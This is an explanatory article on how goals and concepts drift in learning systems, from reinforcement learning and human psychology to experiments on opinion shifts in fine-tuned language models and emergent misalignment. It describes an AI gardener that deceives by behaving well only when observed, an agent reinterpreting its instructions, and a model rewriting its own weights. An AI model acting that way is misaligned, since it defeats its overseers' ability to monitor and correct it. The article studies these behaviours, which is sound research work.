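# Motivational drift and representational drift in learning systems: how goals and concepts can shift during training

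## Goals, representations and the four ways they can change

Motivational drift is an unplanned change, through learning, in what a system values or seeks. Representational drift is a change, through learning, in how a system represents the world. Either can alter what a person, an animal or an AI system ends up promoting, because a system can act on a goal only by using its concepts to identify what the goal applies to.

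The pairing of motivational and representational drift goes back to *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), a book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). In their examples, someone who learns to like mushrooms has changed a preference, while someone who decides that cows are pets, and so deserve a pet's protection, has kept the old preference but applies it to more animals. Herd and colleagues concluded that designs that prevent one of these changes tend to make the other more likely.

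### Weights, representations and training

An artificial neural network consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm measures the network's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Programmers do not specify the features that the network learns to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces.

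A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network. The network computes this pattern anew for each input, using its stored weights. Each layer's activity depends on the layer before it and the weights between them, so changing the weights can change the pattern for the same input. Because many patterns share the same weights, teaching a network something new can disturb its representation of something old and, in the worst case, overwrite it.

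Developers train large language models in stages. In pre-training, they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, which produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and continues with methods that favour certain outputs, such as those that people prefer or those that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics and coding. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training. Researchers can ask the same question of checkpoints from before and after a stage to see whether the answer has changed.

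Learning after deployment takes several forms. In *The alignment stability problem*, a later summary of the chapter, Herd observed that the deep networks of the time did not keep learning once they were in use, and he counted this as one reason for optimism about them. Developers do update released models, often by further fine-tuning. AI agents, which are models that use tools to do longer tasks, carry lessons from one job to the next mainly as text. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a newsletter from August 2026, the software around the model collects files of notes and adds them to the model's input. These notes can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The newsletter also describes a possible future system whose weights change every night based on the day's work, which is much closer to the kind of agent Herd and colleagues had in mind.

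### Reward, learned value and two ways of choosing

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, a number that measures how good or bad a result was. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses the example of a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The goal brings a reward of +50, the cliff −100, and any other square −1. The value of a square is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, often with later rewards counting for less.

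Value therefore depends on how the agent behaves as well as on the rewards. If the agent moves at random, it often falls off the cliff, so the squares beside the cliff have low value even if they are close to the goal. The same squares have high value when the agent follows the best route, although the rewards are identical.

An agent can learn values by correcting its own guesses. In temporal difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r adjusts its estimate V(s) by a small fraction of

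r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the move turned out better than expected, V(s) rises. Over many attempts the corrections work backwards from the goal: the square next to it gains value first, then the square before that. Places that bring no benefit of their own become valuable because they lead to something that does. Herd and colleagues explain motivational drift in people by a similar transfer, in which money, for instance, becomes worth pursuing for itself.

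A trained agent can choose actions in two ways. In model-free choice, it takes the action with the highest stored value for its present state. In model-based choice, it uses a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, then judges the predicted outcomes. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm counts as model-free only if it needs substantially less memory than a full model of the environment would. With 1,000 states and ten actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has ten million entries, while a table of action values has ten thousand.

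Stored values allow quick decisions, but they take a lot of experience to learn and adapt poorly when circumstances change. Jensen shows this by moving the goal to a different square partway through a simulation. A model-based agent soon changed its route once its reward function included the new location, but an agent that relied on learned values had no comparable way to adjust. Prediction requires more computation the further ahead the agent looks, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Animals can use both methods, and one proposed account of human choice is that people plan a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values.

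Learning can shift the two kinds of choice at different points. Stored values are learned, so further learning can revise them directly. In model-based choice, the standard for judging predicted outcomes may stay fixed, but learning keeps changing the model of the world that produces those predictions, so choices can still shift.

### Motivation systems and effective goals

Herd and colleagues define a motivation system as whatever part of an agent evaluates how well an action or line of thought serves the agent's goals, assigning a "worth" to each option. They wanted the term to cover both reinforcement learners and programs with explicit goals. A program built to maximise a single quantity has an explicit internal description of its goal, while an animal's goals are implicit in the relative strengths of different rewards. The definition includes thoughts because no agent can follow every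 line of reasoning, so it must select which ones to pursue.

They also use the term "effective goals", without formally defining it, for what an agent's behaviour in fact promotes, given both its motivations and its way of representing the world. The chapter has no equations, but a simple notation makes the idea precise. Let f turn a situation x into the agent's representation of it, and let g assign a value to that representation. Behaviour then depends on g(f(x)). The effective goal can change when only g changes, as with the mushrooms, or when only f changes, as with the cows.

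A trained neural network may not separate f from g as cleanly as the notation does, since the same weights may implement both. In the discussion under *The alignment stability problem*, Herd said that stability is a much harder problem when a network's goals are part of its distributed representations of the world than when an algorithm maximises a stated quantity. In such a network, it may be unclear whether a change in behaviour began in the motivations or in the concepts.

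### The taxonomy of 2018

Herd and colleagues distinguish changes that are a side effect of learning from changes an agent makes on purpose. Each kind can affect motivations or representations.

| | Change in motivations | Change in representations |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | Motivational drift: a person learns to like mushrooms | Representational drift: a person comes to count cows as pets, and so protects them |
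| **Deliberate** | Motivation hacking: a person accepts an implant that produces constant ecstasy, and earlier goals cease to matter | Representation hacking: an agent that values rabbits runs a simulation of rabbits instead of looking after real ones |

The chapter calls the top left cell "motivation drift". Both deliberate kinds of change count as "wireheading", a word the novelist Larry Niven coined in 1969 for electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. In both, the agent changes itself, or its evidence about the world, to make its goals easier to satisfy.

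That purpose also explains why the cow example belongs in the accidental row. The person does decide to widen the category, but the decision comes from thinking about animals, and its effect on the person's duties is a by-product. Some cases are hard to classify. Herd and colleagues treat Buddhism as representation hacking because it teaches people to reinterpret the meaning of events, but they add that it is probably motivation hacking too.

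Deliberate self-change requires an agent that can modify itself. In 2018 this ability was a conjecture about future machines, but there is now limited evidence for it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace without training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves. The work had not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Because the researchers set the objective of improving at mathematics, the experiment leaves open whether a model would engage in motivation hacking by editing itself to make its own goals easier.

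### Two senses of "representational drift"

Neuroscientists use "representational drift" differently, to describe their finding that the neurons responding to a familiar place or action gradually change over days and weeks while the animal behaves as before. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) propose defining it, for both brains and artificial networks, as a change in the internal representation of a task while the inputs, outputs and performance stay the same. If performance improves or deteriorates, they call it learning or forgetting. They also exclude fluctuations that return to their starting point, since drift in their sense accumulates.

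This is a change of code, in which the pattern that represents a thing changes while behaviour towards the thing stays the same. Herd and colleagues meant a change of meaning, in which a concept comes to cover different things, so a goal stated in terms of that concept applies differently. The person who starts protecting cows does not show representational drift under van der Veldt and colleagues' definition, because the person's behaviour has changed.

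In the notation above, both senses involve a change in f. In a change of code, g(f(x)) stays the same, either because g does not depend on the part of the representation that changed or because g has changed to compensate. In a change of meaning, g(f(x)) changes for some x, such as a cow. Recordings of drifting neurons alone are therefore not evidence that an animal's concepts or goals have shifted. Despite the similar name, "concept drift" in machine learning usually means a change in the data a system receives, and does not imply that anything inside the system has changed.

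### Other ways for a goal to go wrong

Drift implies that a system has moved away from an earlier state. A goal can be badly specified from the outset without any such movement. For example, developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the reward model favours long answers, training will produce a long-winded model because the target itself is faulty. A faulty target can also cause drift, since training towards it may pull a model away from better habits that an earlier checkpoint had.

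Other failures begin in training and stay hidden until circumstances change. Suppose every maze in an agent's training has its exit beside a green door. An agent that has learned to head for green doors will score perfectly, then fail in the first maze where the exit is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An observer who sees years of good behaviour followed by bad might suspect drift, although the agent's goal never changed. Testing an old checkpoint in the new maze can help to distinguish the two. If the checkpoint makes the same mistake, later learning was not needed to produce it.

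Deception is harder to separate from drift because the evidence may be misleading. In *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, Young (2025) distinguishes goal drift, a gap between the goal that people intended and the agent's actual goal, from deception, a gap between the agent's actual goal and its visible behaviour.

Young illustrates this with two AI gardeners, Alpha and Beta, whose owners both want varied native plants in a natural arrangement. Training has left Alpha with a standard of beauty based on symmetry and vivid colour, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons, and it explains the scheme openly. Beta has an accurate model of its owner's taste, but its goal is to save effort, and plain grass takes the least. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and lets grass replace them afterwards.

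The formal version uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let H be the intended goal, A the actual goal and B the behaviour, and let O be 1 when someone is observing and 0 when nobody is. Goal drift means that I(H;A) is low, while behaviour reflects the actual goal equally well with or without an observer. Deception means that

I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0),

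so that behaviour reveals much less about the actual goal under observation. The measure has a weakness as a test of good alignment. Mutual information registers dependence, which is different from agreement, and an agent whose goal was always the exact reverse of its owner's would score as high on I(H;A) as a faithful one. A low score indicates a gap between the goals, but a high score does not show that they match.

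In practice, an evaluator sees only how the agent behaves while observed, and the two failures can look alike under those conditions. Young recommends unpredictable checks, and tests that the agent cannot recognise as tests, to find out whether it behaves differently when observed. Nobody can read H or A directly in a large language model, which Young acknowledges is a serious obstacle. The paper describes a small grid-world experiment that might show the predicted pattern, but gives no measurements from it.

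Young's "goal drift" is also broader than motivational drift. Young describes the framework as static, and it compares an intended goal with an actual one at a single moment. A goal that was wrong from the start therefore counts as much as one that went wrong later, and so does a misunderstood concept such as Alpha's idea of beauty. Evidence of drift in the stricter sense requires measurements before and after some learning. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, uses the same phrase for an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. This can happen during one long task, with no change to the weights.

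## Motivational drift: how learning creates and reweights goals

Learning can change what an agent seeks by making it value something for its own sake that it once valued only as a means, or by strengthening some of its motives relative to others. An agent that can reason about itself may also reach new conclusions about its goals. Decades of conditioning experiments support the account of how value spreads from rewards to the things that predict them, while the account of change through self-reflection rests mostly on argument.

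### How a predictor of reward becomes rewarding

Suppose a light comes on in a cage and food worth 1 follows. The animal already values the food, but the light has no value for it yet. Temporal difference learning corrects the light's stored value by a fraction η, the learning rate, of the prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s). If nothing of value follows the food, the rule reduces to a form given in lecture slides from Princeton (2022):

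V(light) ← V(light) + η[1 − V(light)].

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first pairing raises the light's value from 0 to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.271. After n pairings the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 after ten. The steps shrink because the food surprises the animal less each time. Starkweather and Uchida explain that a cue gains no further strength unless events violate an existing prediction.

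The light, which at first only predicts food, becomes a reward because it starts to produce prediction errors of its own. Nothing signals that the light is about to come on, so the animal's expectation rises from 0 to 0.65 when it does. Without discounting (γ = 1), the prediction error at that moment is also 0.65, although no food has arrived. Only the food produced this kind of error signal at first, and now the light's signal can teach the animal something new.

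Next, the animal gets a lever that turns on the light, and the feeder is disconnected. The first press raises the lever's stored value from 0 to 0.065, a tenth of the light's value. The animal starts learning to press for the light, even though pressing has never produced food. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. Herd and colleagues extend it from sights and sounds to concepts. In their account, people attach reward value even to vague abstractions such as truth or the idea of doing new and rewarding things.

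In this simple model, the light's value still depends on the food. Each time the light comes on without food, its value falls by a tenth, so ten presentations lower it from 0.65 to about 0.23. The lever's value rises to a peak of about 0.25 after nine or ten presses, then declines too. The animal keeps pressing the lever for the light for a while after the food ends, then stops.

A model-based planner calculates values from its model when it plans, so it has no stored value to unlearn. Once it learns that someone has disconnected the feeder, its next calculation gives both the light and the lever a value of zero. Learning this may itself take experience, but a single correction to the model then changes every plan that relied on the feeder working.

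### Why some goals outlive their origin

Many human goals do not appear to fade at all after they lose their payoff. The calculation above predicts that they should, immediately in a well-informed planner and gradually in an agent with stored values. The psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) describes a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, yet his longing for the sea has grown. Allport's other examples include a miser who learned thrift in poverty and keeps hoarding after escaping it, and a good workman who cannot do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money.

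Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for the way a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, as a tree no longer draws on the seed it came from. He thought the link between an adult motive and its origin was purely historical. He was arguing against theories, including Freud's, that traced every adult motive to a few instincts or drives that remain its source of energy.

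Allport knew that ordinary conditioning could not explain this, because a dog stops salivating at a bell that food no longer follows. He therefore looked for habits that outlasted their reward. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when fully fed. In another experiment, a researcher painted rats' ears with an irritating film. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. These experiments are weaker evidence than the human stories, if the stories are true, because they cover only weeks of behaviour and a slowly fading habit could produce the same results. Allport noted that the ear experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent.

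William McDougall, a psychologist who traced human motives to instincts, had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practised activities turn into motives, the most practised ones should have the greatest pull, yet nobody feels driven to get dressed for its own sake. Allport responded by amending the theory, arguing that only unfinished skills and pursuits supply their own drive. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, while an adult walks to get somewhere. Interests such as science, art and craftsmanship last because nobody ever completes them. The amendment fits the workman and the miser well but the rats badly, since cleaning an ear is a routine movement with nothing left to perfect.

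Some of Allport's examples also have more ordinary explanations. Temporal difference learning revises the value of something only when the agent encounters it. The banker no longer goes to sea, so he has no disappointing voyages to weaken his attachment. That could explain why his longing persists, though not why it grows. The workman encounters his work every day and may draw new rewards from it, such as pride. In that case his motive depends on those rewards and is not self-sustaining. Allport dismissed the behaviourist version of this explanation, in which stray cues such as fine weather reawaken an old interest, because he thought it left too much to chance, but he had no experiment that ruled out hidden rewards.

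Modern experiments show people holding on to goals over much shorter periods. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to keep their choice, although they had invested nothing in it. In other experiments, people pursuing a goal reacted when that goal lost value but increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives.

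Holton and colleagues see such stubbornness as useful because it saves the effort of constant reconsideration and protects long-term plans from passing temptations. It also supplies motivation when the real reasons are too remote to guide action. People might start a football match for exercise and company, but during play they try to score, because they can't work out which pass would best serve those reasons. They can then keep pursuing the substitute goal after it has stopped serving the reasons behind it. Holton and colleagues list when and how a goal becomes rewarding in its own right as an open question.

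One finding in the review gives reason to doubt that planning protects against outdated goals. In a task with several steps, participants tended to choose a goal by its stored value and then plan flexibly how to reach it. An agent built this way could plan well for an obsolete goal, because the planning that might expose the problem starts only after the agent has chosen the goal. Herd and colleagues suspected that an artificial agent would need a similar shortcut, at least to decide which lines of thought to pursue.

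Herd and colleagues applied the idea of acquired value to a case from a 2016 thesis by Pärnpuu. A Christian helps the poor because God commands it and rewards it with heaven. The Christian later loses the faith but keeps helping, and now defends it as common decency or with a new moral philosophy. A pure planner would have stopped helping after losing the belief in heaven. Herd and colleagues propose that helping had acquired reward value of its own through its association with the central religious goal.

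Herd and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but this case cannot confirm it. Believers do not experience heaven during their lives, so this person did not learn to value charity by repeatedly receiving the promised reward. The person did experience gratitude, sympathy and the approval of friends, which continue after the loss of faith. The person may also have cared about the poor from the beginning, with religion supplying only the justification.

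### Reweighting the motives an agent already has

An agent can drift without acquiring a new goal if the relative strength of its competing motives changes. The AI researcher Alex Turner gave an account of this kind in 2022 as part of shard theory, in which a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. By Turner's definition, value drift occurs when such rewards substantially change the relative influence of the shards that are active in everyday life.

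Turner's main example is Alice, an atheist who is dating Rick, a religious man. She has developed shards that favour making Rick happy and being liked by him. Conversion would serve both, but her other values would oppose converting just to please him. The Rick shards therefore favour going to church for reasons her other values can accept, such as respect, curiosity or more time together. She goes, finds the visits rewarding, and begins to develop a religion shard. Eventually she converts. The drift occurs as the religion shard gains strength, well before Alice would call herself a believer.

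A small calculation shows how the central step could work. It uses a standard method from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, which makes rewarded actions more probable. Let Alice's probability of going to church be

p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)),

where h is the sum of the weights of whatever considerations are active. Give "Rick will be there" a weight of 1 and "this is a church service" a weight of 0. With Rick, h is 1 and she goes about 73% of the time. Alone, h is 0 and she goes half the time. After a visit that brings a reward R, the method raises the weight of each active consideration by αR(1 − p), where α is the learning rate.

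With α = 0.5 and R = 1, the first visit with Rick raises both weights by about 0.13, because the update strengthens whatever was active at the time, even though only Rick's presence had made Alice more likely to go. After ten rewarded visits, the weight on the service itself is about 0.74, and she would go alone about 68% of the time. This would take longer if that weight started out negative, as an atheist's might.

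The same feature leads to one of Turner's stranger conclusions, that a person would become more altruistic if she received an artificial reward while completely believing that she was rescuing a puppy. Learning inside a brain can respond only to what the brain represents, since it has no direct access to the outside cause of a reward. If captors blindfolded someone, convinced her that she was tasting a lollipop, and imitated its taste by electrical stimulation, she would come to like lollipops more, but she would not come to like electrodes. Turner regarded this method as impractical for people, who cannot fool themselves so thoroughly. A commenter added that it would also require drift to come from rare and predictable events, because an agent that constantly pretended would be useless.

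Policy-gradient methods, by construction, strengthen the tendencies that produced rewarded actions. The claims that human values consist of shards and that some shards disguise a plan from others are conjectures. Turner admitted being confused about how the disguise would work. One reader objected that if all the shards use the same model of the world, the atheist shard should be able to predict the conversion as clearly as the Rick shards can.

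Another commenter offered a version without the disguise. Alice's mind produces fragments of plans, such as sitting close to Rick or seeing him pleased, and she acts on a combination that none of her values strongly opposes. Reward then strengthens every part of the experience, including the church, and she converts although no part of her aimed at it. This version explains the same events with fewer assumptions. It also makes the change clearly accidental, whereas in Turner's version part of Alice steers towards it, which blurs the line between drift and deliberate self-modification.

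### Change by reflection

An agent that can reason about its own goals might change them as a result. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, explores this possibility for a future language-model agent. The imagined agent is as capable as a focused human, behaves well, and has some long-term memory and no secret aims. Its developers have trained it to be helpful and harmless, to complete whatever task a user sets, and to reason carefully about hard problems.

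Suppose a user asks this agent to evaluate a product. After sorting the customer reviews, the agent works out that it was sorting them because the user wanted an evaluation. An agent that works well on long tasks has to move from subgoal to parent goal in this way, and it could continue past the user's request to consider why it follows users' requests at all. It follows them because training made it do so, but neither the agent nor anyone else can say exactly what goals that training produced.

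One objection is that an agent that wants to fetch coffee has no reason to question that goal, since it won't fetch the coffee if it decides to want something else. Herd accepts this, but replies that the agent does have reason to understand its goals better, because it is likely to fail if it misunderstands them. A neural network's goals are imprecise, so there is something to investigate. The agent might conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its creators intended. It might also decide that "following instructions" has only ever meant acting on earlier text in its input, which it could write itself without any human. Memory could turn one unusual conclusion into a lasting change.

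Training on long tasks discourages this because it penalises an agent that fails its task by abandoning it halfway. Herd argues that this pressure weakens once the agent stops abandoning tasks, so training produces roughly enough resistance for the situations that occurred in training but doesn't guarantee it in others. The same training also rewards careful thought about what a goal means. Developers could specifically train an agent not to question its highest goals, but they would have to avoid harming its ability to interpret instructions.

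A reader commenting on the essay gives the strongest reply, which is that being able to think about a goal doesn't mean being able to give it up. People can ask why they get thirsty, and even decide they would rather not, but they still get thirsty. Developers have used an enormous amount of computation to make language models follow instructions, perhaps shaping them more thoroughly than anything shapes particular thoughts in a human brain. On this view, a model could discuss that goal at length and still follow instructions.

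The comparison with thirst is only partly convincing. The body keeps producing thirst no matter what a person concludes, whereas instruction-following is a learned behaviour that runs through the same network as the model's reasoning. Herd makes a similar point about kindness. Human brains have mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as a child grows up and reconsiders its beliefs, and language models lack them. The amount of training is a better argument, but it only shows how firmly a model follows instructions in familiar situations, not what it will count as an instruction in strange ones. The commenter allowed that a model might learn a faulty version of the goal or find a creative misreading. This includes much of what worries Herd, because the agent Herd describes doesn't need to reject its instructions if it can reinterpret them.

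Experiments could settle some of this, but in September 2025 Herd had found none that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals at length. The closest, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, examined whether models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly between subgoals and parent goals. Herd also tried a single long conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. With considerable prompting, the model produced many of the arguments for reinterpreting its goals, and it raised largely on its own the idea of preventing its future self from doing so. Such a conversation is evidence of what a model can say about its goals, but changes in behaviour need separate tests. Researchers have measured some shifts in language models after other kinds of training.

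Even a confirmed case would be hard to classify. If the agent had already learned the troublesome goal in training, reflection would only reveal it, just as a new maze reveals that an agent has learned to seek green doors. If the agent reaches a new conclusion, stores it and later acts on it, its motivations have drifted. If the agent still aims to follow instructions but now counts its own notes as instructions, its goal is the same but its concept of an instruction has changed.

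### Hard cases for the definition

Similar problems arise with much simpler agents. Someone who stops taking the bus may have come to dislike buses, which is a change in preference, or may have discovered a faster train, which is a change in belief about means. Observing the person's journeys won't show which change occurred, but changing the circumstances can. If the train closes and the person happily returns to the bus, their preference probably did not change.

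Habits complicate the picture, because they too can persist without a payoff. Removing the payoff and blocking the usual route are two separate tests, and together they distinguish three possibilities:

| What drives the behaviour | When the payoff disappears | When the usual route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that it leads to something else | The agent stops once it learns of the change | The agent looks for another route while the payoff remains |
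| A habit | The behaviour continues, at least for a while | The behaviour falters |
| A goal valued for itself | The agent continues | The agent looks for another route |

Allport's well-fed rats kept acting without a payoff, but habit could explain this. People can pursue goals more flexibly than habit allows. Holton and colleagues give the example of a cook who drives to a distant shop for lasagne sheets when the nearest one has run out, and never considers making something else. The cook keeps the same goal and changes the means. This doesn't show that the cook values lasagne for its own sake, because dinner is still a payoff.

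When an agent drops a subgoal, its motivations are usually working as they should. A cook who stops shopping because a friend has invited her to dinner has lost nothing she cared about. Keeping a subgoal that no longer serves its original purpose can be a sign of drift, as when a miser who once saved to escape poverty keeps saving after he has escaped it. This kind of drift may not change behaviour at first. A believer who gives to charity to reach heaven may come to value charity for its own sake, but he will act the same way as long as he has faith. The change shows only if he loses his faith, perhaps decades later. A test that finds no change in behaviour therefore cannot rule out motivational drift, and when behaviour does change, the drift may have occurred much earlier.

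The definition also applies whether a change is good or bad. Allport described mothers who at first resented an unwanted child but came to love it through caring for it. He thought that children, who start out selfish, become civilised by the same process. Cocaine also reweights motives, in a way few people would choose in advance. Turner likewise said that value drift need not be bad, and gave anger management as an example of a good change.

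Asking whether the agent endorses a change can help separate growth from corruption, but the answer depends on when one asks. A mother who dreads the drudgery ahead might refuse the change beforehand and be grateful for it later. Someone who took a pill that made killing enjoyable might also approve afterwards, because the pill would have altered the values they use to judge the change. Approval in advance is harder to corrupt, but relying on it alone would rule out many of the changes people call growing up.

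Anger management is also hard to classify because the person chooses it. The change is planned, so it is not motivational drift. It is not motivation hacking either, since the aim is to behave better, not to make existing goals easier to satisfy. Deliberate self-improvement therefore does not clearly fit any of the four categories from 2018. For language models, the classification also depends on whose plan counts. Developers who train a model to be more polite intend that change, even though the model did not choose it. If the same training also makes the model more eager to agree with whatever users say, and nobody intended that, the added eagerness is drift.

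## What experiments show about changing values in language models

Training a language model to follow instructions can change the political opinions it expresses, even when its developers chose the training data for other reasons. In some experiments, fine-tuning models on a narrow kind of bad answer has made them hostile or dishonest on unrelated subjects. AI agents can also abandon an assigned goal during one long task while their weights stay the same. Researchers have measured these changes in what models write and in what agents do in simulations, so showing that any of them is a change in motivation would require further evidence.

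### How fine-tuning sets expressed opinions

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the opinions of small open models through post-training. They started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion weights and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each question called for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate.

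Each model answered every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives the model's stance distribution. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance over a stage of training:

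M(s) = v′(s) − v(s),

where v(s) and v′(s) are the probabilities of stance s before and after the stage. If the neutral probability rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude is 0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its eventual peak or low point, with "close" meaning within the 95% confidence interval. A drift time of 0.09 means that the stance had all but reached its extreme after 9% of the training steps.

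When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed (0.01) and that of a supportive one rose by 0.15. These differences matched the training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions in general, so the shifts in opinion were by-products.

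However, the large shift towards neutrality may be weak evidence of a change in values. GPT-3.5 often gave noncommittal answers to contested questions, and a model that imitates them will score as neutral whichever side it would choose if pressed.

Preference optimisation, the usual next stage, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues compared three algorithms. PPO trains a reward model on the pairs, then rewards the language model for high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned version. DPO directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a reward model, using the fine-tuned version as a reference. SIMPO drops the reference and stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one leads by a set margin.

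Models trained on two popular preference datasets mostly kept the stances they had learned in fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal. That description fits the results for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 in their results table, but it fits climate change less well, since SIMPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20.

They suspected that the algorithms could learn little about values from the data, because preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in opinion. To test this, they generated one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table gives the change in the probability of supporting immigration.

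| Algorithm | Ordinary preference data | Opposing answers, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SIMPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The comparison is rough, since the two sets of runs may have started from different checkpoints. Still, sharper disagreement in the data made a large difference only for DPO. PPO hardly moved the model even when the data favoured the opposing answers (−0.02). Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. DPO strongly amplified a stance the fine-tuned model already tended to take, but when the data favoured a stance the model rarely took, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it.

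The models were small, and the researchers did not examine what pre-training had contributed. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues on Google's Gemini models as evidence that fine-tuning has a similarly dominant role in safety behaviour.

### Amplified and inherited opinions

Real training data mixes opinions in unequal amounts, and a model might copy the mixture, exaggerate it or smooth it out. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which happens, using American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ. They had 200 questions that divided people by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. For each division, they built 11 training sets, in which one group's opinions made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%.

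The main measure is the agreement score. Suppose a model answers 100 of the party questions, giving the Democratic majority's answer to 60, the Republican majority's answer to 30 and some other answer to 10. Its Democratic agreement score is 60/(60 + 30), or about 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each party's majority answer equally often. If 60% of the training examples were Democratic, this model has amplified the imbalance by about 0.07.

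Liu and colleagues trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

Every training path amplified the imbalance in the data on questions that the data had covered in different wording. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions, so it was not just an artefact of recording only the most likely answer. That method would make a model that gives one answer with 60% probability and another with 40% look completely one-sided. Amplification was weakest on the two paths that ended with GRPO. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores stayed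 close to the mixture in the data.

The models' opinions on questions that training had not covered moved in the same direction, but less far. They were most sensitive to changes in the mixture between 30% and 70%, and levelled off outside that range. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers, such as a tendency to answer like a member of one party.

Next, Liu and colleagues tried to remove opinions a model had already learned. They prepared 11 versions of a Llama model whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version again on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all 11 to 0.5 with a roughly balanced dataset (40% to 60% Democratic opinions). DPO on balanced data left the models near their starting points, and neutralising a strongly partisan model with DPO required a clear majority of opinions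 from the other side. This agrees with the partial shifts that Bhatia and colleagues saw with DPO.

Some partisan models never reached 0.5 on the paths that included GRPO, whatever the mixture. This may be because GRPO reinforces the better answers among those a model samples, so it has nothing better to reinforce when the model gives the Democratic answer every time.

Opinions also spread from one model to another. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues had partisan teachers answer questions that did not ask for an opinion, including school mathematics problems, and trained students on 5,000 answers at a time. Even so, students whose teachers favoured one group agreed with that group more than students whose teachers favoured the other. The difference appeared for every teacher path, student model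 and type of task, although its size varied.

Liu and colleagues taught the models these opinions deliberately, so only the amplification and the inheritance could count as drift. Both findings concern multiple-choice answers from small models, and a group's majority answer does not show disagreement within the group. The amplification still occurred when the researchers mixed general task data into the opinion data, and when they started from models that already followed instructions.

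### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more alarming change than a shift in opinions on immigration or religion. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but some of their answers to unrelated questions contained praise for Nazis, lies or dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means conduct that conflicts with what people want from the model.

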